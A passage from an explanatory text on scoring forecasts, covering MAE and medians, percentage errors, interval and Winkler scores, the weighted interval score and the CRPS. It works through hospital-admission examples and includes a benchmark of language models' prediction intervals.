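The statistician knows the exact distribution every day but reports its mean, and so has a slightly higher MAE than the pessimist, who knows nothing about the current variance. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician reports the median, 0.455σ², and gets an MAE of 0.86, about 11% lower than the statistician's.

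A published improvement of 11% in MAE could therefore come entirely from reporting a different number, without any better knowledge of the future. This is a particular risk when researchers train their own model on absolute error and its competitors on squared error, then compare them all on MAE. The paper's remedy is for organisers either to announce the score in advance or to name the quantity they want, such as the mean or median, and use a score consistent with it.

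A forecaster who has a whole predictive distribution can easily report its median when forecasts are scored by absolute error. In *C2FAR*, Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2023) built a neural network that produces such distributions for electricity use, road traffic, web page visits and cloud computing. They use the median of each distribution as the point forecast because they measure accuracy by total absolute error divided by the total of the outcomes.

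### When the median is zero

Suppose a shop sells one unit of a product on 40% of days and none on the rest. The median of daily sales is zero, and forecasting zero gives an expected absolute error of 0.4. Forecasting the mean, 0.4 units, gives an error of 0.4 on 60% of days and 0.6 on the other 40%, for an average of 0.48. Forecasting zero therefore gives the lower MAE, but a shop that stocked according to that forecast would never have the product to sell.

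Series with many zeros, which forecasters call *intermittent*, are common in retail and spare parts. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average interval between periods with demand in five collections of such series. It was 6.2 days for products in Walmart stores and 9.8 months for spare parts of the British Royal Air Force. For an item that sells on about one day in six, the median is zero unless the forecaster has reason to expect a sale on a particular day.

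A score at the median then does little to separate good models from poor ones. Damato and colleagues fitted five models separately to each series of sales from an online shop. At the median, four of them had scaled quantile scores of 3.07 or 3.08, including a baseline that repeated the quantiles of past sales. At level 0.99, their scores ranged from 6.97 to 7.18, a wider but still narrow range. The researchers scored no levels below 0.5, because the forecasts there are generally zero.

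The organisers of the M5 competition, which asked teams to forecast Walmart's unit sales, avoided absolute error for this reason. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that absolute error would have given better scores to methods that forecast close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales. They used a scaled version of squared error instead. This suits a retailer who wants to estimate expected revenue. For deciding how much to keep on the shelf, an upper quantile is more useful than either the mean or the median. In the 40% example, the quantile at level 0.9 is one unit.

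### Medians don't add up

If ten shops each have an independent 40% chance of selling one unit of the product, and otherwise sell none, the median for each shop is zero, but the median of their combined sales is four. The means do add up to the mean of the combined sales, since ten times 0.4 is four.

Less extreme distributions show the same effect. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary, considers two products with the same skewed distribution of demand, a gamma distribution with mean 2 and median 1.678. The two medians sum to 3.356, but the median of total demand is 3.672 if the products sell independently, about 3.42 if their sales have a correlation of 0.78, and about 3.83 if the correlation is −0.66. The separate medians are not enough to calculate the median of the total, because it also depends on how the two demands move together.

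Companies nevertheless often want *coherent* forecasts, in which the figures for individual products and shops sum to the figure for the region. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) argues that requiring coherence makes little sense when forecasts are scored with the MAE, unless the distributions are symmetric. A forecaster would have to give up accuracy at one level of the hierarchy to make the forecasts add up. Squared error avoids this conflict because means are additive. It was also the natural choice for the M5 competition, where teams submitted forecasts only for individual products in individual shops and the organisers summed these to get the higher-level forecasts.

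Other quantiles have the same problem. The commentary notes that the 95% quantile of total demand at several sites is almost always smaller than the sum of their individual 95% quantiles, because the sites rarely all have exceptional demand at once. A company that stocks each site to cover 95% of outcomes will usually hold more than it would need in a single shared warehouse.

### What percentage errors reward

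The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the outcome before averaging. A large part of the appeal of percentages is that they have no unit, as *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* collects three surveys of businesses and organisations from 1995 to 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors.

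MAPE divides each error by the outcome, which gives small outcomes more weight, so the best forecast can differ from both the mean and the median. An error of one unit counts as 10% when the outcome is 10 but only 2.3% when it is 43. For the five outcomes above, the best forecast is 12, with a MAPE of 30.4%, compared with 33.0% at the median and 50.7% at the mean. Raising the forecast from 11 to 12 adds 0.10 to the sum of percentage errors and subtracts 0.22. Raising it from 12 to 13 adds 1/10 + 1/12, or about 0.18, and subtracts 1/15 + 1/20 + 1/43, or about 0.14.

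If the outcome has density f(y), the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* calls this the median of order −1. For the gamma distribution with mean 2 and median 1.678, the median of order −1 is 0.693, about a third of the mean.

The problem is worse for the simulated asset. Values very close to zero are so common that any positive forecast can be improved by making it smaller, so no best forecast exists. A forecast of one ten-billionth had a MAPE of 100%, while the statistician, who forecast the true mean, had a MAPE of nearly 26 million per cent. If an outcome is exactly zero, as it often is in intermittent series, the percentage error is undefined.

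This bias affects the choice of methods as well as individual forecasts. Tofallis explains in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically selects those that predict too low. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) notes that MAPE is common in influenza forecasting, where a low forecast could leave hospitals short of beds.

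Dividing by the forecast instead of the outcome creates the opposite bias. In the simulation, the best forecast under this "relative error" was 2.366σ², more than twice the mean, and the optimist scored better than the statistician. Tofallis proposes the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. If an analyst averages the absolute value of that logarithm, the best forecast is again the median, because this score is the logarithmic member of the family of quantile scores in the previous section. If the analyst averages its square, the best forecast is the geometric mean. Neither version works when outcomes are zero.

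### The same median with a different spread

The MAE depends only on the median of each predictive distribution. Suppose a second forecaster gives the hospital the same median of 100 but puts the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles at 98 and 102, instead of 80 and 130. If 140 patients arrive, both forecasters have an absolute error of 40, but the pinball loss at level 0.9 is 9 for the forecast of 130 and 34.2 for the forecast of 102. If 101 patients arrive, both have an absolute error of 1, but the loss at level 0.9 is 2.9 for the forecast of 130 and 0.1 for the forecast of 102.

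Scoring other quantile levels along with the median can reverse a ranking of forecasts. Bergsma and colleagues compared DeepAR, a neural network set up to forecast normal distributions, with a simple rule that repeats the value from the same hour of the previous day. On electricity use, the rule had the lower absolute error, at 6.97% of total use against 7.05% for the network's median. They then scored the quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The rule's score stayed at 6.97%, because a forecast that gives the same number at all nine levels has an average quantile score equal to its absolute error. The network's score fell to 5.60%, so the improvement from its uncertainty estimates was much larger than the 0.08-point difference at the median.

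On visits to web pages, the same network's loss rose from 43.8% at the median to 54.7% over the nine levels. Repeating its median at every level would have given a lower loss than the quantiles it issued.

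## Scoring a prediction interval from its two quantiles

The hospital's 80% interval, from 80 to 130 admissions, consists of two quantile forecasts, at levels 0.1 and 0.9. Adding their pinball losses gives a score for the interval. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, is the same sum rescaled so that it reads as a width plus a penalty for missing:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d.

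Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and 1 − α is its nominal coverage. The distance d is l − y if the outcome y falls below the interval, y − u if it falls above, and zero if it falls inside. For the hospital, α is 0.2, so each admission below l or above u adds 10 to the score. If 140 patients arrive, the score is 50 for the width plus 10 × 10 for the miss, or 150. If 110 arrive, the score is just the width, 50.

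In early papers, Dunsmore and Winkler wrote the score as a reward for the forecaster. Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and said they saw no obvious strategy for gaming it. Gneiting and Raftery point out that no such strategy exists because the score is proper.

### The identity with the quantile scores

The lower end has level α/2, so its pinball loss is α/2 for each unit by which the outcome lies above it and 1 − α/2 for each unit below. For the upper end these weights are reversed. There are three cases:

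| Outcome | Loss of the lower end | Loss of the upper end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | (α/2)(y − l) | (α/2)(u − y) | (α/2)(u − l) |
| Above u | (α/2)(y − l) | (1 − α/2)(y − u) | (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u) |
| Below l | (1 − α/2)(l − y) | (α/2)(u − y) | (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y) |

In the second row, the distance y − l is the width of the interval plus the miss (y − u). The loss at the lower end includes α/2 of the miss and the loss at the upper end includes the remaining 1 − α/2, so their sum includes the whole miss once. The third row works the same way.

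In every case, the two pinball losses sum to (α/2) times the width plus the miss distance. Multiplying this sum by 2/α gives the interval score. Since the quantile score is twice the pinball loss, the interval score is also the sum of the two quantile scores divided by α. With 140 admissions, the hospital's pinball losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9 were 6 and 9. The quantile scores are 12 and 18, so the interval score is 30/0.2 = 150.

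Dividing by α makes scores at different levels hard to compare. If the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 3.51σ on the 80% interval and 4.68σ on the 95% interval. Scores for several intervals can still be averaged, but they need weights, which the next section covers.

Other pairs of quantiles work too, if the penalties on the two sides differ. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, with a penalty of *a* per unit below the interval and *b* per unit above, the best endpoints are the quantiles at levels 1/*a* and 1 − 1/*b*. For example, a hospital that worries more about a surge could set penalties of 20 per admission above the interval and 6.67 per admission below. The best interval would then run from the 0.15 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, which still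 has 80% coverage.

An organiser could also replace each pinball loss with another member of the family of quantile scores described earlier. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show that the interval score is the only choice within that family that does not change when interval and outcome shift by the same amount and that treats misses above and below alike. The only freedom left is to multiply the score by a constant or add a term that depends only on the outcome.

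### Rewarding coverage without counting hits

A forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting an interval with the right coverage, even though the formula doesn't include the number of outcomes that fell inside the interval. Moving the upper end from 130 to 131 makes the interval one unit wider, which always adds 1 to the score. If more than 130 patients arrive, the miss is also one unit shorter, which subtracts 10. For a forecaster who sees a 15% chance of more than 130 admissions, the move lowers the expected score by 0.5 (10 × 0.15 − 1). With an 8% chance, it would raise the expected score by 0.2.

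Moving an end outwards by one unit adds 1 to the score and subtracts 2/α whenever the outcome lies beyond that end. This lowers the expected score as long as the probability beyond that end is greater than α/2. The expected score is therefore lowest when the probability beyond each end is α/2, which gives a coverage of 1 − α.

Under the fixed penalty per miss described earlier, the reduction in expected penalty from widening the interval depended on the probability of a single value. When the penalty is proportional to the distance of the miss, the reduction depends on a tail probability, which determines coverage.

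A second forecaster who gives the interval from 95 to 105, also labelled 80%, gets these scores:

| Admissions | Score for 80 to 130 | Score for 95 to 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 150 | 360 |
| 110 | 50 | 60 |
| 102 | 50 | 10 |

The narrow interval scores better when admissions are between 92 and 108, but by at most 40. Its score is always 210 worse above 130 admissions and 110 worse below 80.

Averaged over many forecasts, the score is the average width plus 2/α times the average miss distance, counting hits as zero. *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes plotting these two averages against each other, because forecasters with the same score can combine them differently. For an 80% interval (α = 0.2), cutting the average miss distance by one admission offsets ten admissions of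 extra average width.

The penalty for a miss grows with its distance from the interval, so a forecaster with fewer misses can have the worse score. Suppose two forecasters both issue intervals 50 wide for ten weeks. One misses once, by 50 admissions, and has an average score of 100. The other misses four times, by 2 admissions each, and has an average score of 58. The second forecaster should still have issued wider intervals, because moving both ends out by 2 would have added 4 to the average width and removed 8 from the average penalty.

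Real comparisons show similar differences. *RareCP* (2026) reports 80% intervals from eight pretrained forecasting models on hourly electricity data, with widths and scores divided by the standard deviation of the series. Toto and Lag-Llama covered 72% and 71% of outcomes, but their scores were 0.29 and 0.51. Lag-Llama's intervals were wider (0.24 against 0.17), and subtracting the widths from the scores leaves penalties of 0.12 for Toto and 0.27 for Lag-Llama. Because the two models missed about equally often, Lag-Llama's misses were on average about twice as far from the interval.

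With small counts, intervals with different coverage can score equally well. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The interval from 1 to 2 covers 80% of outcomes and has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2. The interval from 0 to 3 covers all outcomes and has a width of 3 and no penalty. Both have an expected score of 3, and both are valid central 80% intervals because their ends satisfy the general definition of a quantile. A perfect forecaster of such counts may therefore cover far more than 80% of outcomes without getting a worse expected score.

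A forecaster who can adjust the intervals only crudely may also get the best score away from the nominal coverage. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. They centred a normal distribution on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to r times the runs' spread. The 90% intervals reached 90% coverage at r = 2.11 but had their best interval score at r = 1.72, where coverage was lower. For the 50% intervals, the two values were 1.78 and 1.56.

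The gap arises because raising r widens every interval in proportion to its own spread. Setting the slope of the total score to zero shows that, at the best r, misses weighted by spread make up a share α. In some cases the five runs nearly agreed by accident, leaving tiny intervals that would miss often. These misses lower coverage as much as any others but have little effect on the best r. Reaching 90% coverage therefore takes a larger r, which makes the wide intervals wider than they need to be. Adjusting each interval separately would avoid this conflict between score and coverage.

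### The narrowest interval with correct coverage

A common rule for choosing between interval forecasts is to discard those with the wrong coverage and take the narrowest of the rest. Gneiting and Raftery tested the idea on a simulated series in which each value depends on the last:

X(t+1) = ½X(t) + ½X(t)ε(t) + ε(t),

where each ε(t) is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Given the current value X(t), the next value is normally distributed with mean ½X(t) and standard deviation |1 + ½X(t)|. Some steps are therefore much harder to predict than others, and a forecaster who knows X(t) can tell which.

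The series comes from Kabaila and He (2001), who used it to ask whether the usual prediction intervals are the shortest ones with correct coverage. They showed that they are not. Gneiting and Raftery compared three 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts:

- Interval I runs between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the true distribution given the current value, so it is ½X(t) ± 1.96 standard deviations.
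- Interval J ignores the current value and always runs between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the series' long-run distribution.
- Interval K has the smallest average width possible with 95% coverage over the whole series.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average score as printed | Half the printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 | 4.8 |
| J | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 | 8.0 |
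| K | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 | 5.3 |

The last column is included because the scores printed in the 2005 technical report, which are negative under its convention, are twice as large as its formula gives. A correct 95% interval for a normal distribution is 3.92σ wide and has an expected score of 4.68σ. Interval I is correct at every step, so its average width of 4.00 should correspond to an average score of about 4.77, and 9.55 is double that. The other two scores presumably contain the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

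Coverage doesn't distinguish the three intervals, and K ranks first on width. I ranks first on the interval score because K's misses are larger. Based on the halved scores, outcomes outside interval I missed it by about 0.4 on average, compared with 0.8 for K and 1.3 for J.

Interval K saves width by covering fewer outcomes at steps that are hard to predict. An extra unit of width captures much more probability when the distribution is concentrated than when it is spread out, so reaching 95% coverage overall with the least width means covering more than 95% at easy steps and less at hard ones. K's formula implies that it covers 98% of outcomes when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 73% when it is 4. Once the standard deviation passes 7.36, the interval shrinks to a single point, so someone relying on K would receive a "95% interval" of zero width when the next value was most uncertain.

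Some versions of the rule would exclude K, whose misses cluster at the hard steps. Askanazi and colleagues, for example, apply the rule only if hits also occur independently from one step to the next. But an analyst who looks only at overall coverage and average width would choose K.

### Why criteria built from coverage and width fail

Engineers have nevertheless built scores from coverage and average width. Abbas Khosravi and co-authors used one of these, the coverage width-based criterion, for wind power, electricity demand and electricity prices. It equals the average width if coverage reaches the nominal level. Otherwise, it multiplies the width by 1 + exp(η × shortfall), where η is a positive number that the analyst chooses.

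Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, show that this criterion is improper. In their example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and tends to fall near either end, with density 12(x − ½)². The true central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, a width of 0.966. A forecaster who knows nothing can issue the interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and the single point 0.5 the tenth time. These forecasts have 90% coverage and an average width of 0.9, so they score better than the perfect ones.

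The interval score ranks the two forecasters correctly. It averages about 0.98 for the true interval, because misses are rare and very short, and about 1.65 for the other forecaster. One time in ten, that forecaster gives a single point, which misses by 0.375 on average and incurs an average penalty of 7.5 at 20 per unit.

Another simple criterion, where lower scores are better, adds c per unit of width and subtracts 1 if the interval contains the outcome. Casella, Hwang and Robert discussed a resulting paradox, which they credited to J. O. Berger. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed and c is 0.1. The correct 90% interval has a width of 3.29σ, so its expected score is 0.329σ − 0.9. A single point has no width and zero probability of matching the outcome exactly, so its expected score is zero. The single point therefore scores better once σ exceeds 2.74, which means that, as with interval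 K, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty when the outcome is most uncertain.

Casella, Hwang and Robert replaced the width with a term that can never exceed 1, which stops the collapse. But Askanazi and colleagues show that this doesn't hold the coverage at a chosen level. For any smooth score that depends only on the width and on whether the outcome fell inside the interval, the best interval has equal probability density at its two ends, and its coverage depends on the score's settings and the outcome's distribution. An analyst would need to know that distribution to choose settings that produce 90% coverage.

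Counting hits works when the organiser fixes the interval's width. A hospital could ask which range spanning 20 admissions is most likely to contain next week's figure, and give a point for each hit. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only score under which forecasters do best by answering that question honestly. Forecasters can't widen the range to get more hits, but their answers also don't show how uncertain next week's figure is.

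### Equal tails or the shortest interval

The interval score is best for the interval with equal probability beyond each end. Many people who ask for an 80% interval might prefer the shortest one that contains 80% of the probability. The two intervals are the same when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. For a skewed distribution such as the hospital's, the shortest interval usually sits closer to the peak and leaves more probability in the long tail.

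Askanazi and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their outcome has a beta distribution (with parameters 1 and 10), whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily. The shortest 75% interval runs from 0 to 0.13. They compare it with a faulty version of the central interval, whose ends are both too high. The faulty interval is 0.19 wide and covers only 70%, yet its expected score is 0.26, against 0.29 for the shortest interval. (The correct central interval would score slightly under 0.26.)

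The shortest interval scores poorly because all the remaining 25% of the probability lies above its upper end, twice the 12.5% that the score rewards. Askanazi and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt interval forecasts altogether. They consider a researcher who receives two series of intervals and knows their nominal coverage but not which quantiles the forecasters used. They conclude that the problem may be unsolvable and recommend asking for full distributions instead.

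Brehmer and Gneiting also showed that, for broad classes of distributions, no score can make the shortest interval the best one to report. They illustrate this with an example from Frongillo and Kash. Distribution A spreads 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. Distribution B spreads 80% evenly between 0 and 2 and the rest evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 80% intervals are 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B.

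Now suppose a forecaster gives A a 99% chance and B a 1% chance. The interval from 0 to 1 covers only 79.6%, so the shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2, and this remains true however small the chance of B. A score that rewards the shortest interval must give 0 to 1 a better expected score than 0 to 2, by some margin, when A is certain. The expected scores change only gradually as B becomes possible, so if the chance of B is small enough, 0 to 1 still scores better even though 0 to 2 is now the shortest 80% interval.

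Brehmer and Gneiting prove similar results for counts and for many continuous distributions, but leave the question open for some important classes, including mixtures of normal distributions. They recommend equal-tailed intervals, partly because a good score exists for them and partly because they remain equal-tailed after a change of scale. For example, taking logarithms of the ends of an equal-tailed interval gives the equal-tailed interval for the logarithm of the outcome, which isn't generally true of the shortest interval.

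A contest organiser can avoid the difficulty that Askanazi and colleagues describe by asking for the quantiles at levels 0.1 and 0.9 rather than for "an 80% interval". The difficulty arises only when the request does not specify the levels.

### Intervals from language models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) used both coverage and the interval score to test large language models. They generated 1,000 questions from news articles, each asking for a number, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the training data of all 11 models tested ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

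None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest, at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would move a well-calibrated model's coverage by only a percentage point or two, so it doesn't explain the shortfall on these questions. Coverage was worst for large quantities. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000.

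The models ranked differently on the interval score. Because the answers ranged from fractions to very large numbers, the researchers applied the score to logarithms, so the penalty for a miss depends on the ratio between the answer and the nearest end of the interval. GPT-5.1's intervals covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4's, 74.6% against 75.3%, but its score was clearly better. Claude Opus 4.6 covered only 73.6% but also beat GPT-5.4 on the score, 7.00 against 7.32.

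In a side test where the models received background information but could not search, a larger gap in coverage came with almost no difference in score. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.1's intervals covered 77.1% of outcomes and Claude Opus 4.5's covered 65.4%, but their scores were 7.43 and 7.45. Opus must have had narrower intervals, smaller misses or both, by enough to make up for missing more often.

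Qin and Andriushchenko attribute GPT-5.1's advantage over GPT-5.4 to intervals that are better concentrated around plausible outcomes. That may be right, but coverage and the score alone can't establish it, since GPT-5.1's intervals may have missed by smaller distances. The two models' coverage differs by about seven questions in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When it didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Even the standard prompt, which asked for a "prediction interval" with a lower end, a median and an upper end, didn't state that the two tails should have equal probability. A model that gave the shortest 90% interval for a skewed quantity would have followed the instructions but scored worse.

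These results are for models available by April 2026. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so later models may have narrowed the gap. *WhatIf-Bench* (October 2026) tests a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the task is to continue numerical time series, and the score is a weighted quantile loss. That score can't show whether language models' 90% intervals now contain 90% of the answers.

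## Averaging over many levels to score a whole distribution

The interval score uses the two ends of the hospital's forecast and ignores the median. Averaging the quantile scores at all three levels takes in everything the forecaster reported:

| Level | Forecast | Quantile score if 140 are admitted | Quantile score if 110 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
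| 0.9 | 130 | 18 | 4 |
| Average | | 23.33 | 6.67 |

Epidemiologists call this average the weighted interval score (WIS). As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole predictive distribution.

### What the average rewards

Averaging preserves the incentive to report honestly. Each reported quantile affects only its own term, and the expected value of that term is lowest at the true quantile. Reporting all the true quantiles therefore minimises every expected term, and so the expected sum. This also holds when the terms have non-negative weights. Gneiting and Raftery prove a more general version, in which each level can use a different member of the family of quantile scores.

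The average is proper, but it isn't strictly proper for the distribution. Suppose two forecasters both report quantiles of 80, 100 and 130. One spreads the top 10% of the probability evenly between 130 and 140, and the other between 130 and 400. They always receive the same score, even if 390 patients arrive. Adding the level 0.99 would separate them, because their quantiles there are 139 and 373. But two distributions can always differ between neighbouring levels or beyond the outermost ones, so no finite list of levels makes the score strictly proper.

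### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS removes this gap by using every level. It is the integral of the quantile score from 0 to 1:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫₀¹ 2L(q_τ, y) dτ,

where q_τ is the quantile of F at level τ. Most textbooks define it instead as a squared distance between two distribution functions:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here 1{y ≤ x} is the distribution function that someone who knew the outcome y in advance would forecast. It is 0 for x below y and 1 for x at or above y.

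The hospital example shows why the two definitions agree. Let p be the forecast probability that a given bed will stay empty. A manager who plans for the quantile at level τ prepares the bed only if τ is greater than p. If a patient needs the bed, each level at which the bed was unprepared adds 2τ to the score, and integrating 2τ from 0 to p gives p². If the bed stays empty, each level at which the bed was prepared adds 2(1 − τ), and integrating this from p to 1 gives (1 − p)². In both cases the bed contributes the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the bed stays empty and 0 if it is needed. Since p is the value of F just below the bed's number, adding up the beds gives the second formula. For a continuous outcome, the same argument uses thin slices of the scale instead of beds.

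For example, the forecaster gives bed 131 a 90% chance of staying empty. If 140 patients arrive, the bed is filled and the forecast for it adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 to the CRPS. If 110 arrive, the bed stays empty and the forecast adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. This squared difference is the Brier score, a common score for yes-or-no forecasts, so the CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds.

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace the identity to a 2007 paper by Laio and Tamea on hydrological forecasts, which derives it using integration by parts. Fakoor and colleagues add two steps that the earlier derivation skips. They handle the jump at the outcome and show that the boundary term vanishes if the forecast distribution has a finite mean. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so a different distribution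 can no longer match the true one's expected score.

The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. A forecast of 100 patients, made with certainty, has a distribution function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 100. If 140 patients arrive, the outcome's function jumps at 140. The two functions differ by 1 between 100 and 140 and are equal elsewhere, so the CRPS is 40. We can therefore use the CRPS to compare a probabilistic forecast directly with a point forecast.

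Many forecasting models produce simulated outcomes, and a third formula suits them:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from the simulated values to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best forecast would be a single point at the median. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectations have a closed form:

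CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal. Its average for a correct forecast is σ/√π, or about 0.564σ. This explains the 0.56 that the ideal forecaster scored in the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery.

### The weighted interval score

The WIS builds the same average from intervals. For a median m and K central intervals, where interval k leaves out a total probability α_k and has interval score IS_k,

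WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k] / (K + ½).

The weight α_k/2 undoes the division by α_k that makes interval scores at different levels hard to compare. Bracher and colleagues point out that any non-negative weights would keep the score proper, but these standard weights make it equal to the average quantile score. Doubling the top and bottom of the fraction gives

WIS = [|y − m| + Σ α_k × IS_k] / (2K + 1).

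The absolute error |y − m| is the quantile score of the median, and α_k × IS_k is the sum of the quantile scores at the two ends of interval k. The numerator is therefore the sum of all 2K + 1 quantile scores, and the denominator is 2K + 1, so the fraction is their average.

The hospital's forecast has one interval, with α = 0.2. If 140 patients arrive, the interval score is 150, so the WIS is (20 + 0.1 × 150)/1.5 = 23.33. If 110 arrive, the WIS is (5 + 0.1 × 50)/1.5 = 6.67. Both match the averages in the table of quantile scores.

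Published versions of the score differ in scale. The 2014 energy forecasting competition averaged pinball losses, which gives half the WIS, or 11.67 for the outcome of 140. Fakoor and colleagues add up the quantile scores without dividing by their number, which gives 70. Neither choice affects rankings on a fixed set of levels. However, early preprints by Bracher and colleagues gave the median twice its present weight and divided by K + 1, which gives 27.5 for the same forecast. Code written from those preprints may rank forecasters differently. Bracher and colleagues later changed the definition because the earlier one didn't exactly equal the average quantile score.

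### Width, overprediction and underprediction

Because each interval score is a width plus a penalty, the WIS splits into three parts. Outcomes below an interval or below the median count as overprediction, and outcomes above as underprediction. For the hospital's forecast:

| Admissions | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.33 | 26.67 | 0 | 30.00 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
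| 110 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 140 | 3.33 | 0 | 20.00 | 23.33 |

When 100 patients arrive, the median has no error, but the width of the interval still adds to the WIS. When 140 arrive, the WIS is well below the median's absolute error of 40, because the upper quantile was closer to 140 than the median was.

Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare two models from FluSight's 2016/2017 season. KCDE estimates a distribution from similar past situations, and SARIMA is a standard time-series model with a seasonal pattern. For forecasts one week ahead, the average WIS was 0.25 percentage points for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. The models' intervals were about equally wide on average, so the difference came from the penalties.

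Coverage alone would have suggested that SARIMA was better, because its 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes while KCDE's covered all of them. KCDE's intervals were too wide, and narrowing them slightly would have improved its score. But KCDE still scored better because its intervals were about as wide as SARIMA's and better placed. One season of weekly forecasts is only modest evidence about which model would do better in another year.

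The width measures sharpness, as Bracher and colleagues say, but their reading of the penalties as a measure of calibration can mislead, because a perfect forecaster also incurs penalties. If the outcome is standard normal and the forecast is exactly right, the average WIS on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's levels is 0.50, made up of 0.21 for width and 0.29 for penalties. The next section describes a different decomposition that isolates miscalibration.

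### How the choice of levels changes the score

The Hub asked for 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. These give the median and eleven central intervals, with nominal coverage of 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, plus 95% and 98%. Other organisers choose other levels, and the choice affects the size of the score even when the forecast is perfect.

For a correct standard normal forecast, the expected pinball loss at level τ equals φ(q_τ), the height of the density at the quantile. Doubling and averaging these heights gives the expected score for any set of levels:

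| Levels | Plain average | Trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | 0.617 | 0.556 |
| The Hub's 23 levels | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 | 0.570 | 0.564 |
| 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 | 0.568 | 0.558 |
| All levels (CRPS) | 0.564 | 0.564 |

The plain average over the nine deciles is 9% above the CRPS because it leaves out the tails, where the expected loss is small. The Hub's average is 11% below the CRPS because four of its 23 levels are concentrated in the tails. Two perfect forecasts could therefore score 0.617 on the deciles in one study and 0.503 on the Hub's levels in another, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the second forecaster was much better.

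The trapezoid rule corrects most of this. It weights each level by half the distance between its neighbours, treating 0 and 1 as the outermost neighbours, and assumes that the score falls to zero at both. For the Hub, the level 0.5 then has a weight of 0.05 and the level 0.01 a weight of 0.0125. Another solution is to use levels at the midpoints of equal slices of the range from 0 to 1. With the ten levels 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, the plain average comes within 1% of the CRPS, closer than the nine deciles come with either a plain average or the trapezoid rule.

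The choice matters less for ranking forecasters scored at the same levels. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 FluSight models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead and found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and the plain average over the Hub's levels. The plain average is also a proper score. An organiser who wants to approximate the CRPS should correct for uneven spacing, while one who cares about particular levels can average the loss at those levels and state which ones they used.

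### Giving the tails more weight

The expected pinball loss of the correct normal forecast is 0.027 at the 0.01 level, about a fifteenth of the 0.399 at the median. An average over many levels therefore depends mostly on the middle of the distribution.

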